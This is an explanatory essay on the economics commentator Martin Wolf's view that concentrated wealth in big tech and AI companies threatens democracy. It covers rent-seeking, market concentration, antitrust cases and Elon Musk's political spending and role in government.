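# Martin Wolf on the economic and political power of big tech and AI companies

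## Who is Martin Wolf, and why does he think concentrated wealth endangers democracy?

Martin Wolf (born 1946) is a British economics journalist who has been chief economics commentator of the Financial Times since 1996. He studied classics and then philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, where he also took an MPhil in economics in 1971. He spent the next decade at the World Bank, then moved to a trade policy research centre. He joined the Financial Times in 1987 and became one of the best-known defenders of free trade and open markets, which is why his later attacks on big business attract notice. For about a decade he has argued that a few technology companies and their owners hold more power than a democracy can safely allow, and in 2026 he extended the argument to AI.

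Wolf says his views have moved in a circle. In a podcast from the Institute for New Economic Thinking (2023), he recalled starting out as a confident Keynesian in the 1960s. He turned towards freer markets after working on India, a poor country that was barely growing behind its trade barriers. The Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s gave him doubts about finance, and the crash of 2007–09 deepened them. Donald Trump's victory in 2016 then made him ask why so many voters had stopped trusting the system. He has also changed his mind about corporations. He dismissed fears of multinational companies as "paranoid fantasies" in his 2004 book, *Why Globalization Works*, as a critic in The New York Review of Books pointed out, but he now thinks their political influence has gone too far. His view of trade has barely changed. He told the Institute for New Economic Thinking that opting out of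 trade is not a plausible choice for almost any country except the United States.

Wolf sets out the theory behind his columns in his 2023 book, *The Crisis of Democratic Capitalism*. He uses "democratic capitalism" to mean the pairing of a competitive market economy with liberal democracy. Wolf borrows four conditions for liberal democracy from the political scientist Larry Diamond: free and fair elections, active participation by citizens, equal protection of everyone's civil and human rights, and a rule of law that binds everyone equally. He defines capitalism as an economy in which markets, competition, private initiative and private property play the central roles. Capitalism also needs the rule of law, because without it, he writes, there is "just larceny".

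### Why markets and democracy need each other

Wolf put the argument most briefly in Prospect magazine in January 2023: "The great thing that democracy and the market have in common is feedback." Companies that cannot sell their products go out of business, and politicians who cannot persuade voters lose office. This works without especially wise leaders, but only if customers can take their money elsewhere, voters can remove a government, and the losers accept that they lost. Wolf called the political half "feedback without death", because for most of history a change of regime meant mass murder.

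Wolf thinks the feedback rests on a moral premise that market economies and democracies share. Both reject inherited status, so nobody gets to rule, or to own the country's resources, because an ancestor conquered them. Once a society accepts that adults may choose their own work and spend their own money, he argues, it struggles to explain why they may not choose their government too. He also points to practical changes that made it harder to keep the vote from the majority. Industrial economies gathered workers in cities, where they could organise, and both employers and armies needed people who could read.

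Wolf also argues that democracy and markets need each other. Citizens of a democracy need a way to make a living that does not depend on the government's favour. If the state makes all the economic decisions, he said on Chicago Booth Review's *Is Capitalism Killing Democracy?* (2023), a podcast episode, power becomes so concentrated that dictatorship follows. Without democracy, he argued, an autocrat or a small group of rich people will rig the economy for the businesses that already dominate it, and he gave examples from Latin America.

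Wolf has come to agree with the economic historian Karl Polanyi that people with votes will not put up with the insecurity of a completely free market. They will demand insurance against unemployment and illness, and the government will grow to provide it. Wolf regards this as close to an iron law.

Wolf also sees a natural tension between capitalism and democracy, which he calls "complementary opposites" in *Crisis of Democratic Capitalism* (Wolf, 2022), an article drawn from his book. Capital moves across borders while democratic states are tied to a territory, and markets give more influence to people with more money while elections give each person one vote. A large middle class keeps the difference between markets and elections tolerable, since people in the middle have something to lose and do not depend on a patron. Wolf takes from Aristotle the idea that a democracy needs a middle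 class independent enough to form its own views, and he repeated it in a Markus Academy (2023) talk. When middle incomes stagnate and wealth gathers at the top, he expects citizens to stop feeling that they share a common project, and demagogues to find an audience.

### Economic rent and rigged capitalism

Wolf objects to wealth gained through economic rent, not to wealth as such. Rent is income above what is needed to keep a resource or firm in its present use, and it often comes from weak competition.

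Suppose one company runs the only ferry across a river and takes in £100mn a year. Wages, fuel and repairs cost £70mn. The owners could earn £10mn by putting their capital into another business of similar risk, so £80mn a year is enough to keep the boats running. The remaining £20mn is rent. If a rival forced fares down until revenue fell to £80mn, the same passengers would still get across and would keep the £20mn.

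Now suppose the rival needs a licence. The owners would gain from spending up to £20mn a year to persuade politicians to refuse it. If £5mn is enough, they are still £15mn ahead, and the passengers have got nothing for the money. Economists call this rent-seeking, and the rent itself funds the lobbying that protects it.

Wolf made this idea central to his September 2019 column, "Why rigged capitalism is damaging liberal democracy". The New Statesman (2019) quoted him defining rentier capitalism as a system in which "market and political power" lets privileged people and businesses extract a great deal of rent from everybody else. The Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo published a translation, *Por que o capitalismo rentista prejudica a democracia liberal* (Wolf, 2019), under a line that named slow productivity growth, inequality and financial shocks as symptoms.

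In a follow-up column, he argued that American markets had become more concentrated, with entrenched leaders and excessive profits. He also noted that the unit cost of financial intermediation (roughly, what the finance industry charges for moving money from savers to borrowers) had not fallen in the United States in 140 years. Computers should have made this work much cheaper, and in a competitive industry customers would have received the savings.

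It is harder to say how much of today's inequality comes from rent. In the book, Wolf reports that the top 1 per cent of Americans captured more than half of the growth in pre-tax incomes between 1993 and 2015. We cannot tell from that figure alone how much of their gain was monopoly profit and how much was the reward for better products. Wolf blames "powerful economic forces" for part of the damage, including new technology, the decline of factory work and the rise of China. Luigi Zingales, the economist who co-hosts the Chicago Booth Review podcast, liked the book but could not tell from it whether capitalism had suffered a temporary shock or had a structural fault, which would need a structural repair.

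### Keeping wealth and power apart

Wolf told Prospect that separating wealth from power "is not normal" and that most societies have never tried it. Absolute monarchs were the richest people in their countries because they ruled them. A merchant who got rich without holding power risked having a king or lord take the money. Liberal democracies, unusually, let some people grow very rich and others govern, and try to stop either group from taking over the other's job.

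Reviewing Wolf in the London Review of Books, the political theorist David Runciman summarised him as describing two loops. In the first, people with money use it to gain power, then use that power to make more money, because there are no democratic checks to stop them. The second occurs when the economy is not independent, so people in power can enrich themselves and use the money to entrench their position. Wolf describes both loops himself, in looser terms.

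His main example of the first is American campaign finance. He told the Chicago Booth Review hosts that court rulings on election spending subvert democracy and push the country towards plutocracy. He also says American policy often follows the preferences of elites over the majority's, and that money in politics has weakened taxation and regulation. In the 2022 article he calls the evidence that policy follows elite preferences substantial but names no study.

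The second loop matters most to the rich. "Ultimately what protects wealth everywhere and at all times is power," Wolf said on the Institute for New Economic Thinking podcast. If a predatory ruler holds that power, a billionaire can retire quietly and hope to be left alone, or become a crony. Cronies can do very well, but dictators have often turned on them.

Either loop also wrecks the feedback that Wolf values. A company that can write its own regulations no longer has to fear a better competitor. A ruler who decides which businesses survive can cut off funding to the newspapers and opposition parties that might have removed him. This is the core worry about concentrated wealth, and it applies even if the rich are not unusually wicked, as long as they are rich enough and few enough to act on their interests.

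Free-market critics accept the problem but would instead solve it by limiting the state. A reviewer for CEME, the Centre for Enterprise, Markets and Ethics, argued that so much money enters politics because politicians control so much money, and proposed constitutional limits on the state's power to redistribute. In the ferry example, that would mean abolishing the licence. This is a good remedy where the government created the rent, but it does less about a company that dominates without a licence. Wolf also thinks voters would never accept so small a state for long.

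Oligarchy is rule by a few, however they gained power, so a military junta counts. Plutocracy is rule by the rich. Autocracy is rule by one person whom nobody else can check or remove. A country can keep holding elections under any of them, which is one reason a slide away from democracy is hard to spot.

Wolf has changed his account of how plutocracy and dictatorship are connected. In an August 2016 column, excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, he described two opposite futures, a global plutocracy in which republics survived in form only, and elected dictatorships that brought capitalism back under national control. By 2023 he thought the first would probably lead to the second. He told the Institute for New Economic Thinking that there are many plutocrats and people despise them. Once plutocrats have weakened democratic norms, he argued, an elected leader can use the powers of the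 state to control them along with everyone else. He compares this to the fall of the Roman Republic, though he says the parallel is not exact. He cited Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter as one sign of how far the United States had already moved towards plutocracy, and he calls the politics that wins votes for such a shift "pluto-populism".

### Do capitalism and democracy need each other at all?

Douglas Elmendorf's review in the Journal of Economic Literature (2024) was warm, though he noted that Wolf concentrates on the United States and the United Kingdom. Runciman's main complaint was that Wolf lists reforms without explaining how anyone would get them adopted. The January 2025 review in The New York Review of Books is more fundamentally critical because it disputes Wolf's diagnosis.

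The reviewer argues that capitalism and democracy may have nothing to do with each other. Democracy rests on equality and public responsibility, while capitalism rests on private gain and the owner's right to exclude, and employees do not elect their bosses. Nineteenth-century Britain and America were capitalist without universal suffrage, and during the cold war the United States helped overthrow elected governments in Guatemala, Iran and Chile while remaining friendly to markets. On this view, capitalism is doing fine and threatening democracy, so there is no crisis of a joint system.

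Wolf had already conceded much of this. "Opposites" is half of his own phrase for the two systems, and he himself describes a market as one dollar, one vote. But he writes that neither system can survive in the long run without the other. The nineteenth century is evidence for this, since the vote spread as market economies matured, although he admits that Germany's path was far rougher than Britain's.

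The claim that democracy needs markets seems well supported. The Soviet bloc and Maoist China abolished most private enterprise, and neither had anything like free elections. The claim that capitalism needs democracy in the long run is much weaker. China has combined capitalism with one-party rule for more than four decades, and Wolf calls that model a significant challenger. He replies that it tends towards corruption and cronyism, which damage both growth and legitimacy. He may be right, but "the long run" is so open-ended that it is hard to say what would disprove the claim.

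This disagreement matters little to the argument about technology companies, because Wolf and his critic agree that very concentrated wealth endangers democracy. They disagree about whether capitalism would suffer too, and so about whether the rich have a selfish reason to accept limits.

### Dated list of writings

Wolf has applied the theory to technology and political power in a run of columns, including some on deepfakes and AI regulation. The main dates, with one postscript from the book, are these:

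- November 2017, "Taming the masters of the tech universe": the technology giants have become so powerful that governments need to respond.
- September 2019, "Why rigged capitalism is damaging liberal democracy": privileged people and firms use market and political power to extract rent from everyone else.
- December 2019, "How to reform today's rigged capitalism": weak competition, high inequality and a degraded democracy feed an unstable system.
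- June 2026, a warning about the concentration of economic power.
- 2026, "The Great Undoing", the postscript to Penguin's updated edition of *The Crisis of Democratic Capitalism*: the United States under Trump is leading a march towards corrupted capitalism fused with authoritarian rule.

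## Why does he expect technology and AI to concentrate economic power?

Wolf's *Taming the masters of the tech universe* (November 2017) picked out eight technology giants among the world's 100 most valuable companies. Five were American (Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook), two were Chinese (Alibaba and Tencent) and one was South Korean (Samsung). Their shares were worth $4.7tn in total. Wolf gave this as 30 per cent of the value of the other 92 companies, which works out to about 23 per cent of the value of all 100.

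The share is now much higher. Based on the values in PwC's *Global Top 100 companies* (2026), the eight largest technology firms made up about 40 per cent of the $51.8tn total at 31 March share prices. EY's *US tech companies continue to dominate global stock markets* (2026) puts technology firms at 57 per cent on 30 June, or $35.2tn out of $62.0tn. But EY counted all 38 technology firms in the top 100, while Wolf counted only the giants, so 40 per cent is the fairer comparison. By 30 October Apple was worth $5.03tn and Nvidia $4.93tn, according to The Straits Times' *Apple overtakes Nvidia to become world’s most valuable company* (2026). Each was worth more than Wolf's eight companies combined in 2017, before adjusting for inflation.

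The companies at the top have changed less than their market values. Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon, all on Wolf's list, were still among the five most valuable companies in March 2026. The newcomer was Nvidia, which makes the chips used to train and run AI models. Al Bayan's *«إنفيديا» تتراجع إلى رابع أكبر شركة في العالم في القيمة السوقية* (2026) reported that Nvidia had fallen from first to fourth by 20 November.

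### What Wolf concluded from the numbers

Wolf based his argument on the gap between Apple's book equity of $134bn and its stock market value of close to $900bn. He thought the gap had to reflect expectations of lasting "super-normal" profits, which are economic rent in his theory, and that only a monopoly could earn them. A high share price does not prove that a company has market power, though, and Wolf allowed that the valuations might be excessive.

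This inference is a little hasty, because accounting rules leave most of the value of research, software and brands off the balance sheet. A company with good products can therefore show a large gap even where competition is strong. Wolf did say that the monopoly might come from innovation and economies of scale, without any bad behaviour.

He also worried that Apple had more money than it could use. Its net income for the year was over 40 per cent larger than its fixed assets, and its long-term investments were almost six times as large. Wolf called it "an investment fund attached to an innovation machine", which drained demand from the economy because it took in far more than it spent on new equipment. This worry applies much less to the companies now building AI. The left-wing magazine Jacobin's *Nobody Asked for AI* (2026) puts big tech's capital spending since the AI boom began at $1tn,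 nearly all of it on data centres, chips and energy.

Wolf's tax proposal has held up better. He argued that a lower corporate tax rate would not make a company like Apple invest more, and that a good tax would fall on monopoly rent. He wanted a higher rate, with an immediate deduction for the full cost of any investment. Suppose a company invests $100 and gets back $110 a year later, the least its shareholders would accept. With a 30 per cent tax, the deduction saves it $30 at the start, and it pays $33 at the end. It has put in $70 and kept $77, still a 10 per cent return, so the tax does not discourage the investment. If monopoly power raises the payoff to $150, the tax bill rises to $45 and the state gets a share of the rent.

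Wolf called national taxes "inescapably defective" for global technology companies because nobody can say exactly where they produce anything, which makes it hard to decide which state should tax them. He also suspected that countries without technology giants could not prosper by using other people's inventions.

### What makes technology markets concentrate

In his 2017 column, Wolf briefly attributes tech companies' dominance to innovation, economies of scale and scope, and "network externalities that lock in customers". Fuller explanations come mostly from other people.

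A service has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Sellers go to the marketplace with the most buyers, and buyers go where the sellers are, so a rival with better software but no customers has little to offer either group. The economist Paul Krugman thinks network effects are the main reason for today's giant technology fortunes. In *Talking AI With Martin Wolf*, the transcript of a podcast he recorded with Wolf in June 2025, Krugman said he still does a lot of work in Excel because everybody knows how to use it. He had no idea whether AI would strengthen such advantages, and thought it might even help people buy from smaller sellers. A chatbot is about as useful to you whether or not your neighbours use it, so the effect is probably weaker for AI than for social media.

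High fixed costs also favour the largest firm. Suppose a program costs $1bn to write and $1 a year to supply to each user. The first year costs $101 per user with 10mn users, but only $2 with 1bn. A smaller rival with equally good engineers cannot match that price. This is what Wolf means by economies of scale, though it applies less well to AI than to ordinary software because every answer uses computing power and electricity.

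Wolf did not mention data in 2017. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), adapted from a speech at the European Parliament, names it as one of three bottlenecks in AI, along with computing power and the models themselves. An established platform collects data by running its services, while a newcomer has to buy it or do without. According to the speech, developers also get stuck because they build their applications around one company's model. When OpenAI changed the way programs connect to GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations.

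Wolf names the purchase of rivals as one way economic power becomes concentrated. Suppose a dominant firm earns $10bn a year, but would earn only $4bn if a start-up grew into a serious competitor that also earned $4bn. Competition would reduce the dominant firm's earnings by $6bn a year, so it can offer the founders more than the $4bn a year they would make by staying independent. Customers pay for the deal through higher prices.

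AI also requires expensive computing power, which Wolf and Krugman discussed in their conversation. Wolf said that few firms could afford such "stupendous" investments, and that most of those were already big in technology. OpenAI was new, but it had Microsoft's backing. Krugman was struck that a business built on information needed so much physical capital, such as server farms and electricity. According to Brookings, three companies control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing, so a start-up may have to rent its computers from a competitor.

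Krugman wondered how much of the advantage came from being an incumbent and how much from having a lot of money. This matters for how long dominance lasts, because a rich outsider or a government can pay for data centres but cannot so easily buy a billion users who are all connected to one another.

### From lost jobs to concentrated power

In a June column, *We have to manage the AI revolution* (Wolf, 2026), Wolf saw "a good chance" that AI would in time devastate the labour market, increase inequality and concentrate economic power in a tiny number of businesses and people. Political power would follow economic power, and this, together with the other threats from AI, would create "an enormous risk of an autocratic overthrow of democracy", which he said was already happening.

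Wolf does not explain how lost jobs would enrich a few AI companies. An insurer that spends $60mn a year on claims staff might replace half of them with an AI service costing $10mn. The workers would lose $30mn in wages, the AI supplier would receive $10mn and the insurer would be $20mn better off. Strong competition among insurers would pass most of that $20mn to customers through lower premiums, and strong competition among AI suppliers would push the $10mn price towards the cost of running the service. Job losses can hurt workers in any market, but they create a few giant fortunes only where competition is weak.

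Wolf admits that the evidence on jobs is mixed. He cites a 2025 International Labour Organization overview that found that one in four workers worldwide had an occupation with some exposure to generative AI, but only 3.3 per cent of employment was in the most exposed category. Exposure does not necessarily mean losing a job. By contrast, he quotes the investor Vinod Khosla, who is certain that AI will do 80 per cent of the valuable work in 80 per cent of jobs. *Pity the policymakers in the AI jobs tsunami*, a column on the Financial Times's Chinese site, contrasts the IMF chief's warning of a "tsunami" with a more reassuring study of 25,000 workers in Denmark.

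There are some early signs of displacement. In June 2025 Krugman described a sudden fall in job openings for new American graduates, though he could not separate the effect of AI from other shocks such as tariffs. In September the inequality economist Branko Milanovic wrote in *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI* (2026) that AI could complement some workers, but that so far we mostly see it replacing them, including programmers. The devastation Wolf describes is still a forecast, but he thinks the uncertainty is a reason to prepare.

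Wolf worries most about AI displacing graduates. He told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Martin Wolf on Why Trump’s Economic Revolution Never Happened* (2026), that this could cause a crisis that "makes deindustrialization look trivial". Factory closures shook the working class, but this crisis would hit the educated middle class and their parents, who run most institutions. It would also weaken the group that Wolf thinks keeps democracy stable.

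Inequality is already growing at the very top, even without mass unemployment. Fortune (2026) reported an estimate that record AI investment added $550bn to the net worth of American technology billionaires in 2025. Krugman was more hopeful. He grew up on a street where plumbers lived alongside middle managers like his father, and he thought AI might bring that back by making office skills less valuable and practical skills more valuable. This would narrow the gap between groups of workers, but not the gap between workers and owners. Wolf asked Mounk whether we could really have a technological revolution that mainly benefits the owners of "fifteen or twenty companies".

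The market values support Wolf's claim that a few firms are gaining economic power, but with some complications. According to PwC, the "Magnificent Seven" (Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla) grew faster than the rest of the top 100, but their lead in annual growth fell from 32.5 percentage points in 2024 to 10.8 in 2026. AI also threatens some established companies. Fortune reported that investors sold about a trillion dollars' worth of software shares when the AI developer Anthropic released tools for office work in early 2026.

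Wolf says that "fierce competition among businesses" is driving AI forward, which is in tension with a theory of monopoly profits. Companies that spend $1tn trying to outdo one another may compete away the excess profits they hope to earn. But Wolf is predicting the eventual outcome, and fierce competition can still end with one or two winners.

Krugman gave an example from outside AI of how economic power becomes political power. He said that cryptocurrency firms apparently accounted for about 40 per cent of corporate spending on the recent American election, although he thinks crypto has no economic value. If he is right, companies can buy influence without having a useful technology, and the political danger Wolf describes could arise even if AI disappoints.

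### Sharing the gains

Wolf argues that "a good part of the increased income and wealth must be shared", but he does not say how in the June column. His 2017 tax on monopoly rent is an obvious candidate, and with Mounk he raised the ownership of capital, without proposing a scheme. Taxing AI profits and paying the money to households would reduce inequality but leave the same few people in control of the companies. Spreading the shares more widely could also spread the votes that come with them.

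Either version is harder outside the United States. American firms make up 75 per cent of the value of PwC's top 100, so a country such as Britain could lose jobs to AI while the profits went to companies it can barely tax. Sharing also requires a government that can still resist pressure from the people it taxes, which helps explain why Wolf wants to begin before they become more powerful. Some of them have offered to share voluntarily. Fortune reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his six cofounders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, but they would still choose who benefits.

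### DeepSeek and the spread of knowledge

Wolf raised the main objection to his own argument in January 2025, after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek startled investors with a cheap and capable model. In *We will have to learn to live with machines that can think*, Wolf (2025) said the lesson was that knowledge spreads, and that "no country is going to monopolise these new technologies". If an outsider can catch up cheaply, size and capital protect the leaders less than they hoped. He also told Krugman in June that DeepSeek seemed to cast doubt on the idea of "infinite economies of scale and scope" in AI.

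Yet the January column also warned that successful AI might lead to "techno-feudalism", with even greater concentrations of wealth. The two claims are compatible because one is about countries and the other is about owners. If two American and two Chinese companies shared the whole world market, four companies would have all the business even though no country had a monopoly. Each company might be even more dominant at home if its government kept foreign competitors out.

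DeepSeek would be a bigger problem for Wolf's argument if knowledge spread so easily that any competent firm could sell AI. Varoufakis (2026), the economist and former Greek finance minister, goes further and argues that DeepSeek's free service ended big tech's prospects of selling AI subscriptions. The revenue figures do not fit this claim. Brookings cites researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech who found that closed models, which customers can use but not download, had about 80 per cent of usage and 96 per cent of revenue, so they earned about six times as much as open models for the same amount of use. In *MARTIN WOLF ON THE AI BUBBLE* (2026), Wolf also pointed to huge rises in revenue at Anthropic.

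Some of that difference may reflect better products, and higher revenue doesn't necessarily mean higher profit. Open models also limit what closed ones can charge, since customers can switch to them if prices rise steeply. So far, though, knowledge has spread much more widely than the income from it.

### Competition policy and the court cases

Wolf's view of competition policy depends on whether dominance lasts. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that monopolies are temporary, because new firms with better ideas destroy them. Wolf pointed out that this only happens if the new firms survive, so technology giants "should be strongly deterred from buying up their potential competitors". In a letter, *Martin Wolf, we sure don’t need a Basel Committee* (2017), a reader doubted that technocrats would do better than the masters they replaced. Wolf's rule is narrower than that complaint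 suggests, but it doesn't cover companies that became dominant without acquisitions.

The government lost the American case closest to Wolf's rule. The Federal Trade Commission wanted to undo Facebook's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the commission had not proved that the company, now called Meta, still held a monopoly, given competition from TikTok and YouTube. The decision fits Schumpeter's view that new competitors can erode a monopoly. It also shows how hard it is to challenge a purchase years later, when the market has changed and nobody can know what an independent Instagram would have become.

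The government did better against Google. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying companies such as Apple to make it the default. But in September 2025 he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had become new competitors. He banned exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals, to reduce a data advantage that Wolf's column left out. In a separate case, Judge Leonie Brinkema found in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the online advertising business.

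The European Union has relied more on fines. In September 2024 its top court upheld a €2.4bn penalty against Google for favouring its own shopping service. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500mn and Meta €200mn under the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules in advance for the largest platforms. That September it fined Google €2.95bn over advertising technology. That fine was about a tenth of 1 per cent of what Google's parent, Alphabet, was worth in March 2026.

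## How does he think technology wealth becomes political power, and what does Elon Musk show?

Wolf mostly mentions Elon Musk in passing and has said more about the American state than about Musk. Still, Musk is a good test of Wolf's theory. He runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, controls the social network X, and has tried almost every way of turning money into power.

Wolf's strongest remarks are from *In defence of the state* (Wolf, 2025), published in February 2025, a month after Donald Trump returned to office. He called the administration the "Mump regime", a name he took from the historian Timothy Snyder, to give Musk credit for his "unique role". Wolf called the plan to replace civil servants with loyalists "a coup". He thought some of its supporters wanted the state to obey the leader, while others wanted it to serve the wealthy.

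In *A Second Conversation with Martin Wolf* (Krugman, 2025), recorded in June 2025, Wolf suggested to Paul Krugman that Musk had gone to Washington to close down the government and was shocked to find that Trump did not want to. That November, in Krugman's *Another Talk With Martin Wolf*, Wolf described the administration as "blatantly corrupt" and "in bed with" a very small number of plutocrats. He thought this was worse than the Gilded Age, when industrial magnates dominated American politics. Wolf did not name Musk there, but Krugman brought up Musk's government contracts.

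### Pluto-populism

In a March 2016 column, *Donald Trump embodies how great republics meet their end*, Wolf explained how he thinks the rich win elections (Wolf, 2016). He defined pluto-populism as "the marriage of plutocracy with rightwing populism". He popularised the word but did not coin it. Word Spy's *pluto-populism* entry traces it to 1997.

The rich need this alliance because hardly any voters gain from large tax cuts at the top and a smaller state, so a party that offered nothing else would lose. Wolf argued that wealthy Republican donors won voters through the party's appeals to other grievances, going back to its opportunistic response to the civil rights movement. The donors get lower taxes, while the voters get a party that shares their anger at immigrants and political institutions but gain little financially and may lose money. Wolf told Krugman that the parts of government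 Trump did want to close were those that help very poor people get medical insurance.

Wolf does not think the rich invented all of this anger. In the same conversation, he said there was strong popular demand for an immigration policy that governments actually enforce, and that governments had managed the politics badly.

Wolf expects pluto-populism to drift towards autocracy because the donors cannot control the voters they have recruited. In 2016 Trump offered tax cuts but dropped part of the donors' free-market programme. This let him give Republican voters more of what they wanted than his rivals could, because they needed the donors' money. Wolf doubted that constitutional limits would restrain a president whose voters chose him because he did not believe in those limits. He compared the danger to the rise of Augustus, who kept all the forms of the Roman republic while making himself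 emperor.

The donors may then find they have endangered themselves. In an August 2024 column, reprinted in The Irish Times as *Naivety about Trump threatens all our futures* (2024), Wolf recalled a 1999 lunch with Boris Berezovsky, a Russian tycoon who had just helped Vladimir Putin become prime minister. Wolf asked why he trusted a former KGB agent. Berezovsky replied that in capitalist countries, capitalists hold power. Within a year of becoming president, Putin had driven him out of Russia. Wolf concluded that wealth brings power only where the law protects it, because a despot can take a fortune as easily as he grants one. He wondered whether the "oligarchs" backing Trump were about to learn this too, though he did not mention Musk.

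### How Musk turned money into power

Musk gave about $250mn to Trump's 2024 campaign, according to the British journalist Nick Cohen (2024). The New Yorker described him as the largest individual donor in a single American election cycle. Three hundred billionaires supplied 19 per cent of political contributions in 2024, according to a New York Times analysis cited by Krugman in *Meet the New Bosses, Worse Than the Old Bosses*. Wolf has long criticised American campaign finance, but in general terms.

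Spending heavily does not always win elections, though. In 2025 Musk spent $22mn on a race for Wisconsin's highest court, but the judge he backed lost (The Irish Times, *Elon Musk has damaged himself and shows no signs of stopping*, 2025).

Musk also owns a large part of the media. He bought Twitter for $44bn in 2022, renamed it X and later merged it with his AI company, xAI, according to The Conversation's *Visualising Elon Musk’s record-breaking pay deal*. Wolf has cited the takeover as a sign of plutocracy. A platform's owner can decide which posts spread and who gets banned, but it is hard to measure how many votes this changes. When Wolf asked Krugman in June 2025 how much new media had changed politics, Krugman called the breakdown of the media as much a symptom of polarisation as a cause.

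Wolf has said most about Musk's role in government. Trump put Musk in charge of the Department of Government Efficiency (Doge). Chatham House's *The false economy of DOGE* (2025) describes how Doge went from agency to agency, removing civil servants and cancelling programmes. Musk spoke at cabinet meetings although the Senate had never confirmed him to any post.

Wolf checked Musk's claim that Doge could save $2tn a year. The federal government had spent $6.8tn the year before, and about 78 per cent of its spending goes on social security, health, defence, income support, veterans and interest. This leaves roughly $1.5tn, so Musk could have abolished everything else and still missed his target. Wolf concluded in February that the real aim was to frighten civil servants and replace them with loyalists. By June he was puzzled that a man who could read an income statement had not looked at two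 or three pages summarising the budget. These explanations are a little at odds, but Trump's circle may have had that aim while Musk misjudged how much he could cut.

Musk's companies depended on public money long before his alliance with Trump. Prospect reported that Tesla was facing bankruptcy before it obtained a set of loans, including $465mn from the US Department of Energy, and that SpaceX has grown almost entirely through government contracts. The Tesla loan came too early to be evidence that Musk's donations bought favours.

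Musk's conflicts of interest at Doge are more worrying. According to OtherWords' *Musk’s Trillion Dollar Fortune Is a Flashing Warning Light for Democracy*, Doge set about dismantling the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau on Musk's instructions. X was planning to process payments, which the bureau would have supervised. Wolf had warned in February of "state capture", in which powerful people create the rules for their own benefit, but he did not apply the term to this case. On public money, he told Krugman only that Musk had built his companies with "some government assistance".

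Other writers have covered Musk's interventions in Europe. Da Empoli (2025), in *The unholy alliance*, described the outrage at what Musk told a London rally that the far-right activist Tommy Robinson organised in September 2025. That December the European Union fined X $140mn. Luce (2025), in *Trump is choosing the broligarchs over his base*, quoted the American vice-president and secretary of state attacking the decision, and few political donors can call on a superpower to defend their business in this way.

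SpaceX first sold shares to the public in June 2026. At the end of the first day of trading, Musk's 6.4bn shares were worth $1.03tn, and his Tesla shares brought the total to $1.37tn, according to Axios' *The first trillionaire* (2026). Truthdig's *Musk’s Trillion-Dollar Fortune Is a Stark Warning for Democracy* (2026) quoted a lower Forbes estimate of about $1.1tn. On the Axios figure, another gift of $250mn would cost Musk about 0.02 per cent of his fortune, the same share as a $36 donation from a household with $200,000.

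The voting rules may matter more than the price. Suppose a founder owns 40 of a company's 100 shares, and each of his shares carries ten votes while the others carry one. He has 400 of the 460 votes, or 87 per cent. SpaceX also has a special class of voting shares. Michael West Media's *Merchants have become princes and threaten us all* explains that only holders of the class Musk controls can remove him. Davis (2026) makes the same point in *Does SpaceX herald a new era of corporate dictatorship?*, writing that "Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk." *Merchants have become princes and threaten us all* adds that ordinary buyers give up the right to a jury trial or a class action.

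By then SpaceX included the social network and the AI business as well as the rockets, so Musk keeps control of all three. Thousands of people can now own part of SpaceX without any real say in it, which weakens the hope that wider share ownership will spread power.

### The case that such fortunes are harmless

Wolf worries about what a fortune can do to a democracy, and a trillion dollars buys the same number of advertisements whether or not it was earned honestly. Musk's defenders say he deserves his fortune. The critical essay *A Trillion Dollars Isn’t Worth It* quotes a Fox News article that said he "earned every penny" and a Los Angeles Times piece that called his fortune a testament to human ingenuity. The defenders have a point, since SpaceX and Tesla make things that people want, but their argument doesn't address Wolf's worry.

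The investor Douglas McCormick (2026) argues in *Elon Musk’s trillion dollars aren’t real* that the trillion is only paper wealth. This is a good reason to distrust the headline figure, since Musk could not sell all his shares without pushing down the price. However, he needs to sell very few to fund a campaign, and he can use the votes attached to his shares without selling any.

The economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick argue that we pay too much attention to mega-billionaires. About 3 million Americans are wealthy owners of small businesses, and together they have more than 13 times the wealth of the 400 richest people. Krugman (2026) reports and disputes this argument in *Elon Musk Shows Us Why Oligarchy is a Danger*. He accepts that these owners matter, but replies that the ultra-rich account for most of the rise in wealth concentration since 1979 and are central to big money's growing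 power in politics. It is also much easier for one man to decide how to use a trillion dollars than for 3 million business owners to agree.

### Is the United States an oligarchy?

Wolf calls Trump's rich backers oligarchs, and Krugman talks of an "oligarchic elite". Cohen thinks the label is wrong. He argues that real oligarchs watch one another so that none can become a tyrant. The noble families of Venice, for example, did not let their doge decide things alone. No group of billionaires restrains Trump like this, so Cohen calls him a demagogue. Cohen predicted that Trump could dispose of Musk if they fell out, as Putin jailed the oil tycoon Mikhail Khodorkovsky in 2003 and took his company.

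Trump and Musk fell out in June 2025. Rodrik (2025), a Harvard economist, had predicted in February that Trump's nationalist and technology backers would clash openly. Musk lost his influence in the White House, as Cohen expected, and Trump threatened to cancel his companies' contracts. But while Khodorkovsky went to prison, Musk's wealth reached half a trillion dollars by October and a trillion by the following June. Within six months of the quarrel, Trump's officials were defending X against the EU.

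This largely fits Wolf's lesson from Berezovsky. Trump could take away Musk's place in government, but the law still protected Musk's property, and with it his other sources of power. Wolf expected that Trump's plutocrats might stay safer than Berezovsky. Musk's fall is also weak evidence about other billionaires. Soon after the quarrel, Krugman wrote that the administration was still "stuffed full of billionaires", and that Congress was about to pass a budget bill that they loved and the public hated.

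Part of the dispute is about definitions. The political scientist Jeffrey Winters defines oligarchs by their shared interest in protecting their wealth, which they can do by serving a despot. By this definition the United States clearly has oligarchs. It is much less clear that they govern the country, so Cohen is right that "oligarchy" is a poor name for Trump's presidency.

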